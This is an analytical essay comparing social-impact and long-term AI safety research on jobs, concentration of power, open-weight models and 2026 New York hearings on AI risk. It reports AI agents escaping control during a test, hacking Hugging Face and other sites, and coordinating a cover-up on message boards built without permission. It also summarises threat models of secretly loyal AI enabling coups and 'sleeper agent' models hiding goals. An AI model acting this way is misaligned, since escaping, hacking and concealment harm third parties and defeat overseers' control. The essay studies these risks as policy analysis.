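Safety researchers have mostly summarised the evidence on jobs rather than produced it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study in which writing jobs on an online platform fell by 2 percent in the four months after ChatGPT's release, and writers' monthly earnings fell by 5.2 percent. Another study found that demand for freelance machine-learning programmers rose by 24 percent. Long-term researchers are more interested in what happens if machine-learning programming jobs disappear too.

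A simple argument explains their concern. If a machine can do an hour of an accountant's work for $2, an employer has little reason to pay a person more than $2 for it. As long as some necessary tasks still require people, wages overall need not fall, because cheaper accounting leaves customers with more to spend on whatever people still do. Once machines can do every task, that protection disappears. In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo shows that wages would then settle at the cost of the computing power needed to replace a worker. Total income could be enormous, but workers' share would fall towards zero, and nearly all of it would go to the owners of the machines.

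Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* models the American economy of 2030. It treats each job as a bundle of tasks and considers how AI could assist with existing tasks, automate them, leave them unchanged or create new ones. In its scenarios, if AI raises growth to no more than about twice the normal rate, unemployment stays within its historical range and wages hold steady or rise. If growth is faster than anything in economic history, knowledge workers' wages and job prospects suffer, although society is much richer.

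The two lines of research lead to different remedies. A labeller in Nairobi needs better pay, psychological support and perhaps a union, all possible under existing law. These would not help much in the economy Restrepo describes, where the questions are who owns the machines, how governments tax them, and whether people whose labour nobody needs will keep their political influence. Wilmers and colleagues suggest that technology companies give their workers shares, which would protect the staff of a successful company but not its contractors or the graduates it did not hire.

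In These Times' *Do AI Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?* argues from the labour movement's perspective that the AI industry is already a disaster for workers, whether it booms or fails. Even readers who find this too sweeping can accept that uncertainty about whether AI will eliminate jobs is a poor reason to delay improving them.

### Normal technology or rapid change

The urgency of the second set of remedies depends on how quickly AI spreads. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform the economy. They object to treating AI as "a separate species" that will act on its own.

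Narayanan and Kapoor divide the development and adoption of AI into four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model, and companies turn it into products, such as a code editor. Some people adopt the products early, and later whole organisations rearrange themselves to use them fully. Rapid progress in the first stage doesn't guarantee rapid progress in the last. Factories bought electric motors long before they benefited much from them, because owners first had to redesign buildings laid out around a central steam engine. Adoption should be slower still where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a program that American hospitals used to predict sepsis, which missed two-thirds of cases when outsiders tested it. They expect a growing part of human work to consist of directing and checking AI.

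*AI 2027*, a forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others published the same month, describes a much faster route. In its scenario, AI first takes over AI research, so the next systems arrive sooner and speed up research again. An AI company can adopt its own product the day it works, without waiting for a hospital board or a regulator. On this view, the history of electric motors is a poor guide because motors could not design better motors. Forecasters can also point out that a chatbot needs no new building, and that about half of American employees have tried one at work within four years.

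Critics have also attacked the word "normal". *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* notes that Narayanan foresees chief executives handing most of their big decisions to AI, which seems a strange thing to call normal. The complaint about the label is fair, but we can't infer from it when executives will do this.

The two groups have since co-written Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in which they agree that AI will remain a mostly normal technology until "strong" artificial general intelligence exists, if it ever does. Kapoor and his co-authors also expected existing benchmarks to be saturated by 2028 and AI to keep failing at some routine tasks until at least 2029. Many of those benchmarks are already saturated, well ahead of 2028, but most businesses still don't use AI, so each camp can find support in the past year's evidence.

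Anthropic's own offices are a more useful test, since both theories apply there. By August 2026, its interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked, and output per person had risen. But Wilmers and colleagues found that human attention had become the bottleneck. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote, and that 80 percent of the delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for a person. This is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted about people's work. The forecasters can reply that the bottleneck will last only until companies trust agents to check one another.

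The following observations would help to decide between them.

| | If adoption stays gradual | If AI speeds up its own development |
|---|---|---|
| **Research at AI companies** | People who check the agents' work continue to set the pace | Progress accelerates while people do less and less of the checking |
| **Hospitals, courts and other cautious users** | Years pass between a capable model and routine use | The delay shrinks to months |
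| **Experienced workers** | Wages hold up where AI assists them | Wages fall as AI matches their judgement |
| **Total employment** | People move between occupations | Many occupations shrink at once, with few new ones to absorb the workers |

A wider gap for people aged 22 to 25 would not settle which theory is right, because both allow for it. The earliest evidence would probably come from the pace of research inside AI companies, and those companies decide how much of that evidence outsiders see.

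## Concentration of power: a concern both agendas claim

AI companies' control over evidence is part of the larger problem of *concentration of power*, on which the two agendas are unusually close in their views. Social-impact researchers and long-term researchers both warn that a few people or organizations could gain economic or political control over AI, or through it. They disagree about who will end up with the power, and a remedy for one version of the problem can make another worse.

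### AI Now and the owners of the infrastructure

In 2021 several members of the AI Now Institute joined the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, to advise its chair on AI. ChatGPT came out during their last month there. The institute's next annual report, *Confronting Tech Power* (Kak and Myers West, 2023), gave much more space to market structure than earlier ones had, and argued that "there is no AI without Big Tech."

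Kak and Myers West cited estimates that Google had spent about $20 million on computing to train one language model and that ChatGPT cost $3 million a month to run. Few companies own data centres on that scale or collect as much data about their customers. AI start-ups, which Kak and Myers West compared to "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech", therefore have to rent computing power from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which may be selling a rival model. These large companies can also put pressure on their customers, as Microsoft did when it threatened to restrict access to its Bing search data for those developing possible competitors to GPT-4.

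Customers and governments can become dependent too. *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025) describes how cloud companies added AI features to software that businesses already used, then raised the price. Governments treat the same companies as assets in a race with China, which gives the companies an argument for subsidies and against regulation. Tax exemptions for data centres cost billions of dollars that could have paid for teachers, roads and libraries.

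The evidence for this dependence is good, because much of it comes from prices, contracts and court cases. Some of it would also worry a safety engineer, such as the failure of several hospital systems when part of Amazon's cloud failed in 2017. The evidence that newcomers can't break in is less clear. The leading developers of 2025 were much the same as those of 2023, but in July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released a model that rivals those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Brennan and colleagues also wrote that AI had no profit-making uses, even on the horizon. That now looks wrong, given how many of the companies Anthropic interviewed were already hiring fewer people because of AI. The claim is also hard to reconcile with a fear of the industry's growing power, though they considered that power both real and "vastly inflated".

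Kak and Myers West wanted companies to show that a product does no harm before releasing it, as drug makers do. They also wanted strict limits on the collection of personal data, which would protect privacy and reduce the largest firms' advantage. The two aims can conflict. Google's Privacy Sandbox restricted tracking by other companies, and Kak and Myers West expected it to strengthen Google, which collects data from its users directly.

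AI Now, which had demanded audits in 2017, had meanwhile come to expect less of them. Audits leave outsiders to find the harm, and a company can propose them as an alternative to a ban. Washington state passed a facial-recognition law with Microsoft's support that required audits, although many campaigners had wanted to ban police use of the technology altogether.

By 2025 the institute was calling on governments to break up large technology companies. Brennan and colleagues cited the chip designer Arm as evidence that smaller firms can thrive, because it did well on the stock market after regulators opposed its sale to Nvidia. They proposed a "zero trust" policy that would ban the most harmful uses of AI and not let companies evaluate themselves. They thought workers' organising was "the clearest path" to protection.

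The courts have given this programme mixed support. Judges found that Google held illegal monopolies in search and in advertising technology, and the Justice Department asked the court to make Google sell its Chrome browser. OpenAI offered to buy Chrome, which Brennan and colleagues took as a sign that even the best-known start-up needed a large company's means of reaching users. In September 2025 the judge refused to order the sale, partly because chatbots had begun to compete with search engines. The Federal Trade Commission lost its case against Meta two months later. AI Now had warned that large companies would use AI as cover to escape regulation, but chatbots that take users from Google are real competition.

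### Institutions that no longer need people

In AI Now's account, somebody always gains from the concentration of power, but Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their societies without anybody seizing it. They wrote for readers who worry about extinction, but their subject was wages, taxes and voting.

They started by observing that economies and states serve people tolerably well, for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Economies and states also need people's work. This second reason matters more, but it is easy to overlook because the need has always been there. Shops sell coffee, for example, because people have wages to spend on it. About 60 percent of American national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70 percent of the economy.

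If AI becomes better and cheaper than people at most work, companies that keep people in charge of decisions would lose business to companies that don't. Less money would go to workers, so businesses would have less reason to produce what workers want. Wages are a poor warning sign because, in the model Kulveit and colleagues present, they rise for a while and then collapse before automation is complete.

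States change for a similar reason. A government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials has to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. A government funded by taxes on AI companies and served by automated police needs these people much less. Kulveit and colleagues compared such a government to a *rentier state*, which lives on income such as oil revenue and can often ignore its citizens. Culture also loses a safeguard, because an ideology that ruined its followers used to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it.

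One institution may fail to correct another. If the state taxes AI profits and shares out the money, citizens will depend on it for their income, and it will no longer need their taxes. Companies can also spend their new wealth on lobbying, as tobacco companies did for decades. At first people might be rich but have little influence. Kulveit and colleagues feared that people might eventually be unable to afford land, energy or food.

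The argument is plausible, but the historical evidence for it is mixed. Norway has enormous oil revenues and remains a democracy, probably because its democratic institutions were strong before it found the oil. Rich countries also pay pensions to millions of people who no longer work. But pensioners can vote, and younger workers expect to grow old, so pensions show only that a state will support *some* people who don't work. A social-impact researcher might instead dispute the premise that a state serves its people well while it needs their labour. Arkansas still needed human labour when a computer program cut disabled people's care.

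*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technical progress, even though people who lose their jobs will still have votes and could use them to slow automation. Kulveit and colleagues answered that a country that slows automation may fall behind others that don't. They therefore regarded most limits on AI as stopgaps unless countries coordinate, and admitted that nobody had a concrete, plausible plan.

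### Leaders who no longer need followers

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) deals with the deliberate seizure of power. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, and two of the people who worked on the report did most of the research while employed at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of long-term research. The report starts from the premise that even a dictator needs other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire and officials can leak his plans, but that check disappears if AI systems replace them.

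Forethought described three ways this could help a small group take over:

- **Open loyalty.** A head of state insists that military robots obey him, and in a crisis the army deploys them before anyone has settled what they should do if he gives an illegal order.
- **Hidden loyalty.** The head of an AI company replaces its engineers with obedient AI systems and tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Those systems design their successors, and the army eventually buys some of them.
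- **Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials keep the best systems for hacking, weapons design and political strategy to themselves.

The last danger grows as the number of leading developers falls. Forethought gave three reasons to expect this: training costs are rising, a company whose AI speeds up its own research may leave the others behind, and a government may merge the remaining projects for security. Fewer people inside each company will also have access to the AI once it does the researchers' jobs. If a human-level system needed no more computation than a human brain, one company might be able to run 1 to 10 billion copies by 2030. Working around the clock, about five times a person's hours, they could do the work of 5 to 50 billion people.

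Some evidence supports parts of this argument. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, some with only a few battalions. Researchers have also trained "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it. But in 2025 such deception was crude and easy to discover, and the report concerns AI far more capable than that year's systems. Nobody has observed an AI-enabled coup, so any estimate of how likely one is would be guesswork.

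One recent case is relevant to both agendas. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body that Elon Musk led at first, dismissed federal staff and gained access to citizens' data. Brennan and colleagues called this a power grab that used AI as its justification. It was not a coup, and people rather than AI did most of the work, but replacing officials who might refuse an order is one of the steps Forethought warned about.

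| | AI Now | *Gradual Disempowerment* | *AI-Enabled Coups* |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who gains power** | Large technology companies and their owners | Possibly no person at all | A head of state, military officers or the head of an AI company |
| **When** | Already | Gradually, as AI takes over human work | Once AI surpasses leading experts, plausibly within 5 or 10 years of 2025 |
| **Evidence** | Prices, contracts, court findings, past uses of AI | Economic theory, oil states, corporate lobbying | Past coups, experiments with deceptive models |
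| **Main remedies** | Break up companies, organise workers, ban some uses | Measure and protect human influence, tax AI revenue | Divide control over AI, audit it for hidden loyalties |

### Remedies they could share

All three groups want more disclosure. AI Now wants developers to document their data and design choices. Forethought wants them to reveal what their most capable models can do, including models they use only internally, and who uses them and for what. Kulveit and colleagues want new statistics, such as the share of national income that goes to AI and the share of major corporate decisions it makes. A single law could require much of this, although governments would keep some details from the public for security reasons.

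They could also agree on checks within companies. Forethought recommends independent boards, whistleblower protection, and security rules that bind even the chief executive. In 2018, AI Now asked for whistleblower protection and staff seats on company boards. On public oversight, Forethought wants legislators from all major parties to receive information about the leading projects, and wants armies to buy AI from several suppliers. Using several suppliers would guard against hidden loyalties and the sort of shared failure that brought down the hospital systems.

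According to the long-term accounts, workers' organising will be effective only for a limited time. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, so unions will lose that leverage if AI can replace them. This is a reason for unions to use their leverage soon and to seek rights that would outlast it, such as a seat on the board or a share of the company, which may still be valuable after strikes stop working. Forethought similarly wants AI companies to let employees keep their influence over development even after machines could do their jobs.

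### Competition against safety

Competition policy and safety restrictions are harder to combine. Breaking up the largest companies might produce more developers, each under pressure to release its models before the others. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each developer independently has a 2 percent chance of causing a serious accident in a given year. With *n* developers, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, or about 6 percent for three developers and 18 percent for ten. Competition could also increase each developer's risk if companies cut their testing short.

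A government might therefore allow only a few licensed developers to build the most advanced models. But licensing also keeps out competitors. Required tests costing $5 million would add 25% to the cost of a $20 million training run, but only 0.5% to the cost of a $1 billion run. The licensed companies would also have the expertise that regulators need, which would give them a good chance to influence the rules. Exempting smaller models would help small firms, but not a firm trying to catch up with the leaders.

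According to Forethought, a single national project could reduce racing, spend more on safety and protect its models better from theft. But it would also leave nobody strong enough to check its work for hidden loyalties, and the army would depend on one supplier. Forethought concluded that governments should avoid centralising development unless other risks made it necessary. In one of its scenarios, a government waits until an AI company dominates industry before trying to break it up, and the chief executive responds by having his robots build an army of drones. The scenario is fictional, but it supports AI Now's view that competition authorities should act early.

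More competition among AI suppliers would do little to prevent gradual disempowerment and might speed it up. In that account, companies and states hand decisions to AI because their rivals do, and the switch would cost them less with ten suppliers than with one.

The conflict partly depends on what governments break up. Splitting an AI laboratory in two adds a competitor to the race. Separating a cloud business from a laboratory with the same owner adds no competitor, and it makes it harder for the owner to favour its own model over its cloud customers' models. Forethought also recommends "vertical disintegration", in which different companies carry out different stages of production. Safety researchers would probably find this kind of separation the easiest competition measure to support.

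### The dispute over open models in 2026

Governments had to consider these trade-offs in July 2026. Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had *open weights*, which meant anyone could download the numbers it had learned in training and run or modify it on their own computers. Users of a closed model can only send requests to the company that runs it. Reports appeared that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models, and the industry responded four days later with a joint letter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*.

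The letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), published on 24 July, compares open models to open-source software, which people around the world can study and improve, and which now supports most of the internet. It argues that open models would strengthen competition and spread the benefits of AI more widely. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Palantir were among the first 25 signatories. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google, which mostly offer closed models, signed that weekend, and that Anthropic did not. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories.

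Smaller companies had a lot to lose from a ban. Harry Godfrey of the Little Tech Association, which represents nearly 200 technology firms, called it "an existential threat to hundreds of companies", according to *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026). An open model lets a start-up avoid depending on a company that may also be its competitor, the dependence AI Now had described.

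Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July that his company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He was most worried that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than America's and use it for permanent military superiority or deep repression, and he thought it irrelevant whether such a model had open weights. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight…* that he wanted limits on chip exports and action against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers. Amodei also wanted mandatory safety tests for both open and closed models, and noted that it is hard to apply guardrails to an open model or monitor its use.

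Critics doubted that these rules would treat open and closed models equally. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, argued that Anthropic wanted to ban everything that makes open models good. He has a point about any test that requires lasting safeguards. Users can retrain a downloaded model to remove its refusals, so a capable open model might never pass, and the test would protect companies that sell closed ones. Amodei can reply that Anthropic's models would have to pass too, and that the danger is real because nobody can recall downloaded copies when a flaw is discovered, whereas a company can withdraw a closed model.

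Some long-term concerns count against closed models, however. Closed development makes it easier for a few executives to keep the best systems to themselves. Outsiders can examine an open model for hidden loyalties without the developer's permission, although Forethought wants auditors to see the training data and code as well. It also recommends that most people have access to strategy and planning tools, that defenders of important computer systems get hacking tools first, and that several public bodies oversee military research. A developer can control access this way fairly easily with a closed model, but releasing the weights gives everyone the same abilities at once.

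Testing what a model can do, rather than how its owner controls it, would meet some of the objections on both sides. An open model that can't help anyone build a weapon would pass, even if users could easily modify it. A more dangerous model would fail, and its developer would have to restrict access, whatever the developer's size. To satisfy AI Now, a public body would have to run the test at public expense, because the institute opposes letting companies evaluate themselves and small firms could not easily pay.

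Neither side of the dispute proposed breaking up a large company. Scott (2026), in *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, expected that customisable models would spread through the economy while a few companies built the most advanced ones and helped write the rules for them. These companies also have the sort of political access AI Now warned about. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, whose remarks to journalists suggested that he opposed a ban, had given $26 million to a group supporting Donald Trump.

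Kak and Myers West had argued in 2023 that open models would still depend on the largest companies for computing power. A business that downloads a model for free still has to buy or rent the chips to run it. Nvidia, whose chief executive promoted the letter, sells those chips, and Microsoft, another of the first signatories, rents them out.

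## New York, autumn 2026: extinction warnings and the People's AI Assembly

In late July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had escaped its control during a test and hacked the website of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. (An agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a long task on a computer.) Anthropic then reported that its agents had hacked four other companies, and Meta reported one case. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, compared the disclosures to cockroaches, arguing that anyone who sees one should expect more.

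A month later, independent researchers brought in by OpenAI published a 91-page investigation of the Hugging Face case. About 1,200 agents had taken part. They coordinated the attack and a cover-up on message boards they had built without permission, where they left tens of thousands of messages. According to Futrelle, the agents showed no superhuman intelligence but were persistent and well organised. The people who warned of extinction that autumn could therefore point to an actual incident, unlike the signatories of 2023.

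### A resignation and a call to slow down

Jacob Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. He resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. In the thread announcing his resignation, he wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The posts reached 100 million people, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

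Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, answered that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent.

Days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on "pacing" the most advanced AI. According to Franzen's *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026), he called for cooperation between laboratories and between countries, with more outside observers, and warned that AI might be able to take over the entire internet in 6 to 12 months. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also said that development needed to slow down. Altman and Amodei had signed a one-sentence statement about extinction in 2023, but it did not commit them to anything. They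 now accepted a slowdown in principle, though they still had to agree on one with their competitors.

The public was already uneasy about AI. In a Blue Rose Research poll of about 2,300 people, dated 9 September, 64 percent thought it at least somewhat likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival, and 80 percent expected extensive job losses within ten years. Since the two figures total 144 percent, many respondents must have held both fears. Blue Rose is aligned with the Democrats, and critics had said its earlier AI polls used leading questions.

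Politicians also divided along unusual lines. On 15 September the Future of Life Institute held a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington, with the socialist senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, on the programme, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026). Trump called the fears a "hoax". At the end of the month he signed an agreement with the companies on voluntary safety steps, and Congress passed nothing, so states and cities began to write their own rules.

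### Ten hours at City Hall

On 5 October all 51 members of the New York City Council met as a Committee of the Whole, for the first time since 2022, to hear evidence on the risks of AI. The hearing lasted more than ten hours and 106 people spoke, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts* (2026). Council Speaker Julie Menin had put forward ten bills, but she told Gioino (2026), in *New York City writes bill to rein in AI*, that the council was not looking to stifle innovation.

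The main bill would stop businesses from marketing, selling or deploying an AI system in the city unless a third party had validated it, and would require a "kill switch" that a person operates. Chen (2026), in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*, describes several others:

- Whistleblowers would receive a share of the fines that AI companies pay.
- New Yorkers could sue a company whose weak safeguards let people misuse its system.
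- City contractors would have to report AI safety incidents within 24 hours.
- City agencies would have to report how AI affects their workforce.

The package is broader than the warnings that prompted it. AI Now had asked for outside testing in 2017 and whistleblower protection in 2018, and the report on agencies' staff belongs to social-impact research.

Coxon came to the hearing voluntarily. He told the council that, on the current path, humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI, and that this could end in extinction. He said AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that staff no longer check it very carefully. Two other former researchers testified remotely under subpoena, as Stan (2026) reports in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027* who once worked at OpenAI, said the laboratories were bad at spotting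 misaligned AI and getting worse. He feared their repairs were "duct tape that will fall off later".

Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind, put the chance of an AI takeover at about one in three. Much of his testimony concerned Google's contract with the Pentagon. He had sent DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, 25 pages of proposed terms and oversight measures, and said that Google signed the contract while its senior policy staff were still reviewing his proposals. AI Now's founders had made much the same complaint about Google's drone work eight years earlier.

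OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta sent policy and safety staff. Musk's SpaceXAI stayed away despite a subpoena, and Menin planned to take it to court. She asked each company to quantify the worst-case risk. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI replied that she did not know, and that it made no difference whether the chance of catastrophe was 1, 10 or 20 percent because none was acceptable. Menin called the answer "flippant at best", according to *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026).

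Dwyer's answer was better than that. If every plausible figure is too high, the exact one doesn't affect the decision. She also said OpenAI should not train a model without an "extremely strong case" that people can keep it under control. This standard puts the burden of proof on the developer, as aircraft regulators do. But if OpenAI held itself to it, the company would have to explain how 1,200 of its agents got out of a test. Stan quotes Kokotajlo's reminder that OpenAI took days to notice.

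Jumaane Williams, the city's elected public advocate, asked the companies which guardrail they would resist hardest (NYC Public Advocate, 2026). His press office said the implication was that lawmakers should pursue that guardrail.

The New York City branch of the Democratic Socialists of America (DSA) had called its members to a rally at the council chambers before the hearing. Its invitation, *AI City Council Hearing* (2026), objected that Menin had acted on a "media firestorm" created by a researcher and two chief executives, and called for the council to pass pending bills that dealt with "real harms". The branch's technology group, the DSA Tech Action Working Group, also wrote a guide to testifying. *Listen to New Yorkers Not Billionaires* (2026) suggested talking about facial recognition, electricity bills, software that sets a different price for each customer, the monitoring of workers,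 and AI in war.

The guide described extinction as a danger for the "distant future", but Coxon had given the end of the decade as the date. Whether or not he was right, his claim was about the next few years, the same period that was the subject of AI Now's first symposium.

People concerned with present harms also spoke. Mayu Tobin-Miyaji of the Electronic Privacy Information Center urged the council to act on harms already affecting New Yorkers, according to EPIC (2026), and union leaders testified, according to the headline of WNY Labor Today's *As Artificial Intelligence ‘Threatens’ Workers, Union Leaders & Whistleblowers Testify* (2026). But Izaguirre quoted only Coxon, Menin and the companies in an Associated Press article. This is a single article, but it shows how coverage can give the public only part of a hearing that included a wider range of speakers.

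Business groups disliked the bills for other reasons. According to Tomkowitz (2026), in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, the US Chamber of Commerce argued that the terms "AI model" and "chatbot" were so broad that the rules would cover routine office software, and that companies could not judge the cost of standards nobody had written yet. The second point is fair, because a requirement for third-party validation means little until someone decides what the third party must check.

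The main bill also has a gap that matters more for safety. It covers marketing, sale and deployment, but the Hugging Face agents escaped during an internal test at OpenAI, before any sale. A city can't easily regulate what happens inside a laboratory in California. The 24-hour rule has a similar weakness because it depends on companies noticing what they are required to report.

### The assembly at Webster Hall

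Two weeks later, on 19 October, AI Now and the media organisation More Perfect Union held the People's AI Assembly at Webster Hall, a concert venue in Manhattan. The queue went round the block. Yildirim (2026), in *Zohran Mamdani Backs Major Expansion of New York’s Data Center Moratorium*, reported that the crowd included students with placards against data centres, worried parents, and some employees of companies that sell AI. The evening began with a video of technology executives, and the audience booed them, Musk most of all.

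The 2016 symposium held a closed workshop for 100 experts before opening to the public. Speakers at the People's AI Assembly included Mayor Zohran Mamdani, the former competition regulator Lina Khan, and the writers Arundhati Roy, Karen Hao and Naomi Klein, according to the AI Now Institute.

Mamdani made the most specific commitment. When the actress Ilana Glazer asked, he said he would press the state's governor, Kathy Hochul, to sign the Responsible Data Center Development Act. New York was already the first state with a moratorium, which Hochul had announced on 14 July, according to Weigel (2026), in *Sanders-backed progressives try to make AI the new AIPAC*. It pauses new data centres that use more than 50 megawatts until a state agency has reviewed their environmental effects. The act, which the legislature had passed shortly before the announcement, would lower the limit to 20 megawatts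 and make any data centre above 5 megawatts meet renewable energy and labour standards. It would therefore block a 30-megawatt project that the governor's order allows. Supporters also wanted a law because a later governor could cancel an order.

The people at Webster Hall opposed data centres mainly because of the electricity and water they use and the power of the companies that own them. Safety researchers who want slower development might support the same moratorium, because training and running large models takes a great deal of computing power. But a moratorium in one state won't slow the industry much if companies can build in another, so it probably does more to limit New Yorkers' electricity bills than to control AI.

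Mamdani defended what the city had already done, including a one-year ban on chatbots in schools up to eighth grade and five pilot programmes for high schools. He did not want children to grow up ignorant of AI. Without some fluency, he said, people tend to treat it "as almost divine". He also complained that national politicians talk about AI as an arms race with China and push human concerns aside.

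Khan, whom AI Now's researchers had advised at the Federal Trade Commission, discussed the summer's hacking. Some companies had said they needed an exemption from competition law to agree to slow down and make their models safer. She replied that a company needs no such exemption to keep its products from "hacking other governments". This is right about security, which each company can improve by itself, but it doesn't address the risk that a company will fall behind if it slows down alone. An agreement could solve that problem, but competitors allowed to agree on release dates could also use their talks to keep out newcomers or keep prices high. A government that granted the exemption would need to know what they discussed.

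The assembly did not settle how critics of the industry should regard the danger. Two days later, *How AI divided New York's democratic socialists* (Capelouto, 2026) reported that the DSA's New York branch had split over AI, and that its members agreed the industry was bad but disagreed about why.

### Who gains from a warning

Within days of Coxon's resignation, an argument had spread that talk of extinction benefits the companies that make AI, and the rally and the assembly drew on it. This argument goes further than the distraction argument, which can be true even if nobody involved has anything to gain. Its supporters describe three benefits.

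The simplest explanation for the extinction warnings is that they are advertising. A technology that could destroy the world must be very powerful, and investors want to own powerful technology. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), by Richard Seymour, argues that insiders who warn of extinction are also declaring their own work supremely important and in need of unprecedented investment. Merchant's *The AI extinction narrative is winning out* (2026) traces this kind of sales pitch back to the naming of the field. The computer scientist John McCarthy recalled that he invented the term "artificial intelligence" because he needed money for a 1956 summer study, after a duller proposal had failed. Merchant, AI Now's journalist in residence, thinks the extinction story is now prevailing over Trump's rival story of national dominance, and that Anthropic and OpenAI will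 profit most.

Extinction warnings may also benefit the companies by drawing attention away from AI's existing harms. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) declined to guess what the executives believed, but wrote that existential risk gave them a "highly convenient" way to avoid discussing known harms either way. She found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines.

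The third benefit is influence over regulation. If the main danger is a catastrophe that only a few laboratories understand, legislators will ask those laboratories for help with the rules. In its guide, the DSA accused the council of giving the companies "the spotlight on how to regulate their own technology", and Gebru spoke that month of regulatory capture. Williams's question to the witnesses shows how a legislator can call in the companies without taking their advice.

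The evidence is weakest for the claim that the warnings are advertising. Lennard herself noted that AI shares had fallen during the latest warnings. A fall of a few days proves little, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so its executives had good reason to want investors to think its models were powerful. But they also had reason not to tell those investors what Hubinger said, that the company had no plan for keeping its product from killing people.

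The way the hacking came to light is also hard to reconcile with a publicity campaign. A company advertising its agents' powers would have announced the attacks itself, but outsiders discovered several of them. Reuters first reported that OpenAI's agents had hacked a German wiki, and researchers uncovered an attack on RubyGems, a store of code that much of the software industry uses, before OpenAI confirmed it and called the agents' actions "benign". Security researchers alleged that the agents had attacked more than two dozen other sites, and OpenAI had not acknowledged those attacks when Futrelle wrote.

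The claims of diversion and influence are easier to believe because neither requires anyone to have planned it. An executive may sincerely fear human extinction and still be relieved that the council isn't asking about electricity bills.

### What motives can show

Coxon had expected the objection. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote, adding that executives tended to soften their words for the press and express more fear in private. If so, they do the opposite of what the advertising theory predicts, though outsiders can't check private conversations.

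Probability theory helps to show how far an argument from motive can go. Let *R* be the proposition that the risk is serious, and *W* the event that a certain person warns of it. Then

P(*R*|*W*) = P(*W*|*R*) P(*R*) / [P(*W*|*R*) P(*R*) + P(*W*|not *R*) P(not *R*)].

Suppose we initially put the chance that the risk is serious at 5 percent. An engineer with nothing to gain would have a 60 percent chance of speaking out if it were serious and a 10 percent chance if it were not. Her warning should raise our estimate to 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.095), or 24 percent. Now suppose an executive profits from such warnings and would have a 60 percent chance of giving one in either case. His warning should leave our estimate at 5 percent.

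However, the estimate does not fall to zero, because even if a motive makes someone's testimony worthless, that testimony is not evidence for the opposite claim. To lower the estimate, critics need reasons that concern the AI systems themselves.

The people who gave warnings also have different motives. They estimated different things, too, so the numbers in the table do not show a simple disagreement.

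| | What he or she estimated | Estimate | Position at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coxon** | Loss of control on the current path, possibly ending in extinction | More likely than not | Had left Anthropic |
| **Turner** | An AI takeover | About one in three | Had left Google DeepMind |
| **Hubinger** | AI kills all humans within ten years | More than 10 percent | Employed at Anthropic |
| **Dwyer** | A catastrophe | No number | Employed at OpenAI |

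Coxon and Turner gave up their jobs, which makes a commercial motive unlikely, but they could still be wrong. People who work together for years on the same problem can sincerely come to believe something false, and none of these numbers comes from a repeatable method. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, complained with some justification that journalists repeated the round numbers without asking for evidence.

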